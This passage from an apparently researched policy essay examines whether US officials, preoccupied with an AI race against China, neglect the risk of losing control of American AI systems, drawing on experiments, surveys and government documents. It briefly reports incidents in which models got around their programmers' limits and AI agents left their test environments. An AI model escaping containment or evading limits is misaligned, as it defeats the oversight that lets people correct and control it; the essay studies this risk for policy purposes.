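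The nationalist article did little to change participants' views. The warning about an arms race reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, while the appeal to common humanity had little effect. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured what a nationalist article adds for people who have already heard about the race, so the result does not rule out that talk of a rival changes people's views. The warning also described war between the two countries, not an accident in an American laboratory.

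The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran a survey experiment on autonomous weapons in 2015 and reported it in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, 61% supported the weapons when the text presented them as protecting American soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives. Support was 41% when it presented them as offensive and no more effective. Because the texts differed in both the weapons' purpose and their effectiveness, the 20-point difference does not isolate the effect of protection. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) criticizes the experiment for prompting people to assume facts that favored the weapons.

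People respond to the risk of accidents when they are told about it. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read one of five randomly assigned versions of a scenario and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for the same mission. People were generally averse to the autonomous drone, but those who read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target were much more willing to choose it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Both versions included an enemy, so the experiment can't show how people respond when there is none. Still, participants took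 a technical hazard into account while thinking about a hostile opponent. If officials overlook a similar hazard, it may be because nobody has given them a numerical estimate of it.

In a survey experiment reported by Cheng (2026), signals of a technological threat to the nation significantly lowered positive feelings toward a foreign AI system. The experiment did not cover domestic safety rules.

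*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides the closest laboratory model of a race. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A player who won or tied risked a setback, and the risk rose with that player's own share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

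Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players who faced a maximum of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as players who faced 60%, and a separate measure of risk appetite did not predict players' choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice.

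The effect in the title is less certain. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored each player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, a lead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe choices. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a repeat of the experiment needs to test them as predictions.

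Fernández Domingos and Han also told their players how large the risk could get. The players who cut corners knew they were doing so, so the experiment shows how competition can lead people to accept a self-inflicted risk, but not whether it makes them overlook one. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect everyone.

### From the laboratory to the cabinet room

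Unlike experimental subjects, officials have training, experience and superiors who can hold them to account, but training helps less than one might hope. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which professional financial analysts, working in their own field, were as overconfident as students, and other studies in which students who had learned about the attribution error kept committing it. Joshua Kertzer, who led the group experiments, also compared the effects of 162 experimental treatments on political elites and on the public. He concluded in 2022 that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions.

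Accountability can improve or worsen judgment. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found in a 1999 review that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose opinion they don't know, but tend to adopt that person's opinion when they do know it. An analyst whose president has publicly promised to win the AI race knows what the president wants to hear. The same analyst might examine their own country's program more critically for an inspector who had taken no side.

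Records of real meetings suggest that officials' personal outlook matters as well as pressure. Kertzer and co-authors (2022) collected 2,881 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were. They argue that advisers' lasting attitudes toward the use of force shape what the state does. If so, a president who appoints hawks will hear hawkish advice in quiet years too, and historians who look at that advice only during crises may attribute too much of it to stress.

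The length of an AI race weakens some of these mechanisms more than others. Threat rigidity and the effects of stress should fade when officials have months to collect evidence and consult people who disagree. The stronger reaction to intended harm and the illusion of control can both occur without an emergency. More time might even increase suspicion, because analysts who study a rival's program imagine its motives and strategies as part of their job. In a computer game that Kahneman and Renshon describe, players who spent several minutes doing this became more likely to distrust the other players.

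None of the AI experiments tested the hypothesis about neglect directly. Researchers could do so by giving officials the same facts about a new AI system, telling half of them about a rival's progress, and counting how many in each group list an accident among the dangers. Recruiting enough officials would be hard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) drew on a survey of 111 national security professionals. With that many people split into two equal groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. With a sample the size of Gallup's, they would have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

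## Who is asked to assess what: mandates, secrecy and the gap between private judgement and official text

An official assessment can leave out a hazard even when nobody involved has misjudged it, if no office has the job of reporting it. Unlike the psychological explanations, this one can be partly checked against government documents that set out what offices are supposed to do.

### What the law asks for

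In December 2020, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to send its intelligence and armed services committees a yearly assessment of "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2023) cited this law as the basis for that year's Annual Threat Assessment.

Congress wrote "worldwide" rather than "foreign" and did not define a threat as something an enemy does, so on the wording alone, the director could include the chance that an American company loses control of a system it is building. Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981, makes the research harder by restricting what they may collect about "United States persons", a term that covers most American companies. But the order lets them use public information and whatever a company agrees to hand over, and developers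 publish a good deal about models that misbehave. The agencies would know less about an American laboratory than they might learn about a Chinese one through their usual methods, but they could still write about the risk.

Intelligence agencies have also had to report on the risk of accidents. An earlier law, in the U.S. Code's *Additional annual reports from the Director of National Intelligence*, required a yearly report on the safety and security of Russia's nuclear facilities and forces, including the reliability of controls. A hazard in Russia can therefore fall within the director's work even if nobody intends harm. In 1991 Congress provided for a commission on the future role of American nuclear weapons and on the command, control and safety of Soviet ones, and the commission's name mentioned safety only for the Soviet weapons.

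Members of Congress who receive the threat assessment have described the agencies' job more narrowly than the law does. In the letter that opens the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), they wrote that the core challenge is to stop threats "before they reach our shores or borders", and they listed terrorists, adversary nations, malign cyber actors and transnational criminal organizations. That description does not cover a model trained in California, which is already inside the country. The letter is weak evidence by itself, because a review of the September 11 attacks would naturally list attackers. Still, an analyst who wanted to please these readers would not start with risks from American laboratories.

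### How the work is divided

In June 2026 President Trump signed two directives that show publicly who does what. They are Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The table sets out the main tasks.

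| Office | Task | What the task does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Give priority to foreign AI that threatens the United States | American developers |
| Pentagon and intelligence agencies, as buyers | Bring in the most advanced models quickly | Hazards of models they do not buy |
| The same agencies, as testers | Check that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable | Models still inside a developer's laboratory |
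| National Security Agency (NSA) | Measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models | Whether a model tends to resist control |

The memorandum addresses accidents as well as attacks. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it counts technical malfunctions as AI incidents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the language on testing as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. This is evidence against the idea that officials focused on a rival lose sight of every technical hazard. However, the duty to test covers only AI that agencies adopt, so a company could lose control of a model it uses internally to build its next one without any agency having tested it.

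The NSA's task is narrow in a different way. A benchmark of hacking skill gives the NSA an idea of what a model could do to escape human control, but almost no idea of whether it would try.

Program offices, which buy and field the systems, report progress. The Federation of American Scientists found that many organizations measure success by the rate of adoption, the number of AI systems fielded or the speed of deployment. An office can report all three figures truthfully without mentioning a risk. The military services also test systems using different metrics, assumptions and threat models, so nobody can simply add up their results to get an overall picture.

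A safety test is worthwhile if *a* > *m* × *r*, but the knowledge needed to check this is spread across several offices. Intelligence analysts are in the best position to estimate *r*, the extra risk from the rival for each month of delay. Program offices and developers know most about *m*, the months the test takes, and testers and developers know most about *a*, the risk it removes. Even if they all gave honest estimates, someone would still need the job of comparing them. The staff of the National Security Council could make the comparison, and perhaps they do, but neither directive assigns it to them. The closest thing in the memorandum is a joint strategy for AI risk management. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, the usual goals of computer security.

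At least one small office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessing the safety of new American AI products. As of November 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CAISSI may still be doing good work, but the public and most of the government cannot read it.

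Since October 2026, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has also led AI policy for the White House, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. He is better placed than any predecessor to ask for an estimate of the danger from AI at home and compare it with the estimate of China's program. But he would also be assessing the risks of a policy he runs.

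### Secrecy and dependence on companies

Outside researchers can see only the public mandates. The June memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and that annex could assign the missing task to someone. Secrecy is a weaker justification for the omission in the Annual Threat Assessment. Congress requires an unclassified report and allows a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods, which an estimate based on published experiments would not reveal.

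Secrecy also keeps officials from learning what their colleagues know. The NSA's benchmarking process is classified, and developers can let the government examine a model under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The analyst drafting a public assessment may never see the results, just as RAND's analysts never saw the lower estimates during the missile gap.

The government eventually had its own satellites to monitor Soviet missiles. It has no equivalent for American AI, because much of the evidence about whether a model is misaligned is in the developer's own logs and test results. Under the June order, a developer may volunteer a model for government access for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, but a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory license. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’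 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House added an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry in September, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Officials also need staff who can judge what the companies tell them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that few public employees understand both how models behave and how agencies use them, so agencies rely on contractors and vendors. Companies have readily told Washington about China's progress, as in their 2025 submissions on the AI plan, while officials see evidence about the hazards of the companies' own systems only if the companies choose to share it. Some share quite a lot. But an agency that can't run the tests itself has trouble telling a developer with a safe model from one that has tested less thoroughly.

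### What 111 professionals said in confidence

If officials simply fail to see the danger at home, they should rate it low when asked privately. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, put the question to 111 people in a survey of more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15, 2026, and interviewed 16 of them. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

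Their median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035.

The respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%, but 87% of respondents said 10% or more. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), mistakenly presented the 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen, rather than as the median probability estimate.

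It is less certain what respondents had in mind. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a condition the full report omits when it gives the result. Someone who pictured an agent briefly escaping control would reasonably give a higher number than someone who pictured a permanent loss. The answers about catastrophe suggest that many were thinking of something survivable. Only 26% put the probability of AI causing a disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and most put it between 1% and just under 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

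The most quoted finding is that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is 34 people out of 111, since only 56 answered both questions. About 25 of the 56 (45%) placed the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 9 (16%) in the same range, and 22 (39%) in a lower one, so fewer than half clearly thought the danger exceeded their limit. Even in a random sample of 56, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 13 points either way. Many people would not commit themselves, and 24% said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

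Yet respondents ranked enemies first among threats. The order changed when they were asked about their own side's systems, as the table shows.

| Question | Most frequent choices among the top three |
|---|---|
| Threats from AI to US national security | Adversarial misuse (72%), automated disinformation (51%), security weaknesses in AI systems (39%), people gradually ceding agency to AI (39%) |
| Concerns about the military's use of AI | AI speeding up decisions beyond human command (62%) |
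| Risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems (42 respondents) | Mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations (62%), too much trust in AI under time pressure (62%), systems that people can't interpret (52%) |

A respondent can consistently give loss of control a 33% chance and still rank misuse higher, since misuse may be more likely or worse. But the same community named adversaries when asked about threats to the country and its own machines' mistakes when asked about nuclear weapons. In written answers, the outcome people feared most was an accidental launch or escalation. The comparison is rough, because each question had its own list of options and mostly defense and weapons specialists answered the nuclear one. Even so, it suggests that these professionals' answers depend a good deal on what they are asked to assess. An office asked only about threats to the country will tend to give the answers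 in the first row.

The respondents were close to evenly split on speed and safety, with 38% favoring a "balanced" approach, 32% leaning toward safety and 29% toward speed. The Institute describes this as a slight tilt toward caution, but three points in a group this size is about three people. The difference is clearer among those with strong preferences, as 12% strongly prioritized safety and only 2% strongly prioritized speed. Just 10% would prioritize developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind that prompts most worries about loss of control.

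Respondents also wrote that no framework, threshold or process exists for turning a sign of lost control into a decision. This finding has no percentage because it comes from optional written answers, which the researchers sorted with the help of a language model and then read themselves. One person expected warning signs to appear but doubted that anyone would be prepared for what followed. Another wrote that safety would probably "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development. The counted answers support this finding less directly. Asked for the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. None of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and 48% of them said this depended entirely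 on how the system was built.

Events since the survey may have raised these figures. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) notes that the survey closed just before the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face became known. On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, where lawmakers asked how such agents would fuel cyberattacks and how to hold developers liable, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The subcommittee's formal remit is disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so Congress can evidently take up the subject even when no committee is the obvious one to handle it.

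### From private worry to official silence

If people who do this work privately rate the hazard high while their institutions have no way to act on it, missing mandates explain its absence from official texts better than individual failure to see it. An analyst could believe there is a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI and still spend the whole year writing about Chinese chips, because that is the assignment.

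The strength of this inference depends on who answered the survey. The Institute sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey, and people who already worry about AI were probably more likely to accept. If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them gave a probability of 10% or more. Even if everyone else invited would have said less than 10%, those 97 would make up 28% of the people invited, which is too large a share to support the claim that professionals cannot see the hazard. This calculation does not correct for bias in the invitations themselves, which the Institute sent through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions.

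The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. It also funded the Federation of American Scientists' report, so two of the main sources on weak institutions share a backer with an interest in their findings. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. A funder cannot easily change how a retired general answers a survey, but it could influence which questions are asked. The researchers also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top.

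Few respondents came from the agencies that write the threat assessment, which is a more serious problem for the argument about mandates. Of those with government experience, 21% (about 20 people) had served in the intelligence community, and some may have left years ago. Most respondents had worked elsewhere, though the Institute describes them as the people who write threat assessments. The intelligence analysts who draft the text might be less worried than diplomats and technology advisers.

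Even if the drafters share the worry, missing mandates are only one possible reason for their silence. They might expect that raising the hazard would hurt their careers, as the securitization argument predicts. Or they might have raised it and been overruled by superiors who disagreed. Silenced analysts and analysts with a different assignment would answer a confidential survey the same way, so changing the assignment would be a better test. If an agency received an explicit order to assess American developers and its analysts then wrote about them at length, the missing mandate would have been the obstacle. If they still produced only two cautious lines, fear for their careers or disagreement from superiors would be the likelier cause.

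## What official documents on AI say about the home-made hazard

Outsiders can't easily tell why an analyst stayed silent, but the finished documents are public, so anyone can check how much of their text is about the danger from America's own AI programs. Two pairs of researchers have counted words and labels in such documents, though their counts measure something slightly different.

### Counting the language of security

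Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts, including government reports, statements by scientists and press articles, and marked passages with 30 codes such as "regulation" and "adversary". They then calculated each code's share of the markings in each document. Their clearest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI.

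| Share of all markings in the document | Commission's report | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Securitization theory predicts a gap like this between a body concerned with rivals and one concerned with regulation. But presidents issue executive orders to regulate things, so the order would contain more about regulation whatever its drafters thought of China. The two texts also come from different years and administrations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, and that the president's politics may too, though they call the second idea inconclusive.

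It is somewhat unclear which Commission report the paper coded. Its reference list names the interim report of November 2019, but it counts 696 references to China, which is a lot for an interim report. The final report of March 2021 runs to more than 700 pages and would fit that count better. Both reports predate ChatGPT, so neither can show how officials treat current systems.

Another of their results bears more directly on the hypothesis about neglect. Of the 457 passages they marked for regulation, 19 coincided with the code "catastrophic". None of the 575 passages they marked for militarization did, though about 24 would have at the same rate. However, the zero may only reflect who wrote which text, since the corpus includes statements by international groups of scientists, who often use the word "catastrophic" and seldom discuss weapons programs.

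Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China. They slid a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To separate real associations from the accidents of common words, they used a standard measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

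NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ] / −ln p(*x*, *y*)

Here p(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the term *x*, and p(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together.

In the American texts, the words most closely associated with "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, where *anquan* covers both safety and security, the closest was "stability" (0.242), and in the European texts it was "health" (0.517). Robustness and reliability are properties of one's own machines, and none of the best-connected American terms ("risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system") refers to an enemy. These results appear to be evidence against the hypothesis, but they reveal little about documents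 from the security agencies, because civilian policy texts seem to dominate the American network, where words such as "privacy", "education" and "employment" are central.

Both studies measure how officials talk about security, not what they leave out. Aschenbrenner's essay discusses rivalry with China throughout and still has a chapter on misalignment, while an official could praise reliability in every paragraph and never consider what happens if a system is unreliable. To measure omission, researchers would need to list hazards beforehand from an outside source, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, and have readers who did not know the hypothesis record how thoroughly each document treats each one. Neither study does this. One can apply a rough version of the method by hand to a few documents, though a reader who knows the hypothesis may find what they expect.

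### Six American texts on the four-step scale

The earliest of the six documents is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed that October. Trump's White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) the following July. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. In March the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its Annual Threat Assessment, and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented it to the Senate (ODNI, 2026). In June the White House released a memorandum from Trump that replaced Biden's.

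The table gives each text the highest step that any passage in it reaches, a rule that favors the government.

| Text | Step | Passage that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, October 2024 | 2 | Harm could occur "even without malicious intent" |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 2 | The "inner workings" of the leading systems are "poorly understood" |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | 3 or 1 | "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" |
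| Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | 2 | It is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines" |
| Director's testimony, March 2026 | 2 | Machines "may threaten to autonomously violate" Americans' interests |
| Memorandum, June 2026 | 2 | AI must be "steerable, and controllable" |

At least five of the six texts mention the hazard. The strong version of the hypothesis, that a government preoccupied with a rival forgets the danger at home altogether, is therefore wrong for the United States. A weaker version is still tenable because none of the texts contains an estimate of the hazard. Steps 1 and 2 count as neglect if the government had reason to know about the hazard, and most of the passages in the right-hand column are evidence that it did.

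### Biden's memorandum and its replacement

Biden's memorandum went furthest toward collecting the evidence an estimate would need. It gave the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before release. The tests were meant to show whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior autonomously, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The Institute had to report to the president every year on the results, whether any problem needed fixing, and how good the tests were. These reports would have given him some idea of how much risk a safety measure removes.

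Biden did not order anyone to compare these findings with the threat from foreign competitors. The drafters had little reason to think of it, because they treated safety and leadership as goals that supported each other, with no trade-off between safety and speed to weigh. They wrote that the United States had to build the means to test AI to keep its lead, and that it risked losing ground if it failed to act quickly or to make its AI trustworthy.

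The coverage is also uneven in the way securitization theory predicts. The National Security Agency was to run classified tests for cyberattacks, the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological dangers, and several agencies together for "deliberate" chemical and biological threats. Autonomous behavior got no classified program. The wording about likelihood differs too. Foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI, while accidents and misuse "could" pose significant risks. The classified programs have an innocent explanation, since a test for weapons knowledge involves secrets and a test of whether a model evades shutdown usually doesn't. The difference in wording may reflect experience, because agencies have caught many spies and had never seen a full loss of control.

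Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's and its accompanying guidance. The requirement for a yearly report to the president also lapsed, unless another directive preserves it. Trump's memorandum does not contain the word "safety", which is in the title of Biden's, but it introduces a related term, "steerability". It uses this to mean the ability to shape how a system works internally so that it pursues the aims people set for it, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability.

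Its most specific protection is against deliberate interference by people. Agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Most of these companies are American, so the threat need not be foreign. The rule could also work against safety if a developer discovered that a deployed model was misaligned. The developer could not withdraw the model without first persuading officials, who might know less about it. Whether this adds to the danger depends on how quickly the agencies can recognize the problem and switch the system off themselves.

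### Control research in the AI Action Plan

The introduction to the Action Plan describes a race for global dominance in AI that the United States must win, as it won the space race. Toward the end, its three signatories (Trump's science, AI and national security advisers) promise to prevent malicious actors from stealing or misusing American technology, but only to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks", which may not involve an enemy.

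A later section of the plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), covers research into interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and robustness. The White House is more candid there, conceding that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. It asks the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to lead a program on these problems, and it wants academics to test AI systems for weaknesses at a hackathon. Research like this could reduce the chance of losing control of AI systems.

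The White House argues that unpredictability makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake, and that understanding AI better would let the country use it fully in national security. It thus treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to adoption. This motive justifies the research, but it would not justify slowing down if the research failed, and the plan contains no instructions for that case.

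The plan treats Chinese models differently. It calls for the Commerce Department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to study them for censorship and "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and to publish the results where appropriate. "Alignment" here means political agreement. The plan also calls on the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of advanced models in general, not only foreign ones.

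The plan uses the term "net assessments" for regular comparisons by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies of how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. A full net assessment would include American weaknesses of every kind. The only weakness analysts are sure to find by comparing adoption is that the United States has adopted too little AI, and the natural remedy is to adopt more. An office that already makes these comparisons every year could include accidents and failed tests with little extra work, but the plan does not ask for this.

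### The threat assessment and the Director's testimony

Of the six texts, only the Annual Threat Assessment and the testimony about it have describing dangers as their main purpose. The assessment's passage on AI is about a page long. In it, the agencies call human control essential and write that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment. They don't say how large that risk is or what would happen if the engineering failed.

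The sentences on AI autonomy contain no numbers and no words of likelihood, but the agencies are more precise about other dangers. They write that hostile hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks, and they cite a count of 61 armed conflicts involving states in 2024. In her testimony, Gabbard forecast that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The assessment concentrates on the coming year, but the agencies evidently look as far as nine years ahead when they think a danger deserves it.

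The assessment does describe American programs as a source of danger, but only when the harm comes through an adversary's reaction, so these are not self-inflicted risks in the strict sense. The agencies expect improvements to American satellites to create a security dilemma, in which one side's defenses alarm the other, and probably to push competitors toward new weapons and more aggressive strategies. They report that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, because it might make the United States more willing to attack. They also observe that the American lead in AI is driving other powers to develop their own AI.

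Golden Dome is one of the president's favorite projects, and the analysts still published an awkward consequence of it, so fear of contradicting him is unlikely to be the whole reason they wrote so little about AI accidents. These passages fit better with the idea that intelligence analysts write about what foreigners will do because they are assigned and trained to do so.

Gabbard went a little further than the written assessment. She told senators that people must remain in control of how AI is used and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She describes the machine itself as the threat, so an analyst who adopted her wording would no longer have to enter zero for threat in the usual risk formula when no hostile government was involved.

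She also said that adopting AI at scale "poses risks" even if China does completely overtake the United States. The sentence is odd and may be missing a "not." If she meant that the risks would remain even if China did not overtake the United States, she was describing self-inflicted risk almost exactly. Either way, she treated the danger of using AI as separate from the question of who leads, though she did not say which worried her more.

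### "Imperfect alignment" at the Pentagon

Hegseth's six-page strategy uses the word "race" five times and never uses "safety". Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells the department to treat the pace of learning and adoption as decisive, and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". If he means "alignment" as AI researchers do, this is the plainest comparison of the two dangers in any of the six texts.

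Hegseth may have meant something else. He uses related words twice more, when he describes his strategy as aligned with the Action Plan and when he orders that existing policy guidance align with his directives, and both times he means agreement with policy. If he means the same in the disputed sentence, he is telling staff not to wait until every office agrees, which is ordinary advice about bureaucracy and has nothing to do with AI escaping control. The preceding sentence, about cycle times and adoption rates, fits this reading. But the strategy is about AI models, and Hegseth is familiar enough with how developers shape them to forbid ideological "tuning" a page later. Both readings are plausible, and the text is not enough to decide between them.

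On the technical reading, the strategy is at step 3. Hegseth says how the two dangers compare but not how he weighed them, and he compares them as wholes instead of asking how much each would change with the pace. He also tells officials that they "must accept" the result, which makes it a premise of their work, though they have no way to know what evidence would overturn it.

The strategy drops to step 1 on the bureaucratic reading, because nothing else in it concerns AI that its users cannot control. Hegseth wants officials to approach tradeoffs between risks as if the country were at war, and he sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants to eliminate blockers to a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean that he wants to remove whatever is blocking the tests, or that he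 considers the tests themselves blockers.

Hegseth requires that vendors and the department be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A three-month safety test would miss that deadline unless testers got the model before its release, even if the test was worth the delay. The department must also measure how fast it deploys AI, how much people use it, how it affects missions and how objective the models are, but Hegseth lists no measure that would count accidents.

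The strategy matters for the prediction that stronger threat language goes with less attention to the hazard at home, because its language is the most warlike of the six texts, although it refers only to "adversaries" and never names China. It ranks either highest or lowest on the scale, depending on the meaning of one word. Even on the more generous reading, the hazard gets only half a sentence, so measuring attention by length would support the prediction under either reading.

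### Whether events moved the texts

Michael Klare's article for the Arms Control Association suggests that the documents had already begun to change before the summer of 2026. Klare contrasts the administration's early hands-off approach with the two directives of June 2026, and attributes the shift partly to evidence that advanced models had got around the limits their programmers set. If he is right, this is a clear case of officials responding to a technical hazard during a race.

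Klare gives two other causes, and both involve deliberate human action. Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic also revealed that another of its models, Claude Mythos, was very good at finding flaws in code that hackers could exploit. The directives address these two problems in more detail than they address misbehaving models. The June memorandum restricts what vendors can do to a system, and the June executive order concentrates on cybersecurity, according to a one-page summary on the House Republican Policy Committee's website. Klare is inferring the government's motives from outside, so it is uncertain how much each cause mattered.

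In July and August 2026, AI agents left the test environments that were supposed to contain them. The incidents gave officials a recent example of a risk they had mentioned in general terms, though they were not a full loss of control. They came too late to affect any of the six texts. But Trump's June memorandum had called for a classified annex and an updated directive on autonomous weapons by September 3, and a joint strategy for managing AI risk by October 3. The people drafting these papers knew about the incidents, so a lack of recent examples would not explain it if the finished papers treat loss of control no more fully than the memorandum did.

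An estimate would have helped in the September debate about slowing down. Amodei's call for a slowdown amounts to a claim that the extra time would remove a good deal of risk, while Trump's reply about keeping the lead over China is a claim about the harm delay would do. Each man addressed one side of the inequality, and a government with estimates of both sides could have told them how far apart they were.

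Amodei had warned Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. He may since have come to think the hazard larger or the Chinese threat smaller, or he may have had a different kind of slowdown in mind. A country loses a lot by delaying a month alone, and much less if its rival slows too. So whether China would match a slowdown matters as much to the argument as the size of the hazard, and people who describe AI development as a race assume it would not.

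From September onward the administration also acted through its accord with industry and its two understandings with Beijing. These steps could reduce self-inflicted risk, so by early December rivalry had clearly not prevented the government from acting on it. But a government can act against a hazard without measuring it. In public, Trump still ranked the dangers as he had before, putting victory over China first and treating safety as something that victory would help provide.

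The Annual Threat Assessment for 2027 will be a better test than any speech. It will have the same readers and fall under the same law as the 2026 edition, and the main differences will be the incidents and a new director who also runs AI policy. If it includes an estimate of the hazard, or even a graded likelihood, that would suggest earlier editions left one out more for lack of evidence than for lack of permission. If it again has only two general sentences about human control, lack of evidence will be a much weaker excuse.

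### Secrecy and selective reading

A defender of the government could reply that the real analysis is secret. The threat assessment says that policymakers can get more information in a classified setting, and Biden's memorandum, Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum all refer to classified annexes. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*, an opinion article, argues that critics expect too much of an unclassified report, because its judgements rest on large volumes of information that the agencies can't reveal. Somebody may well have written a step 4 assessment that the public will not see for decades.

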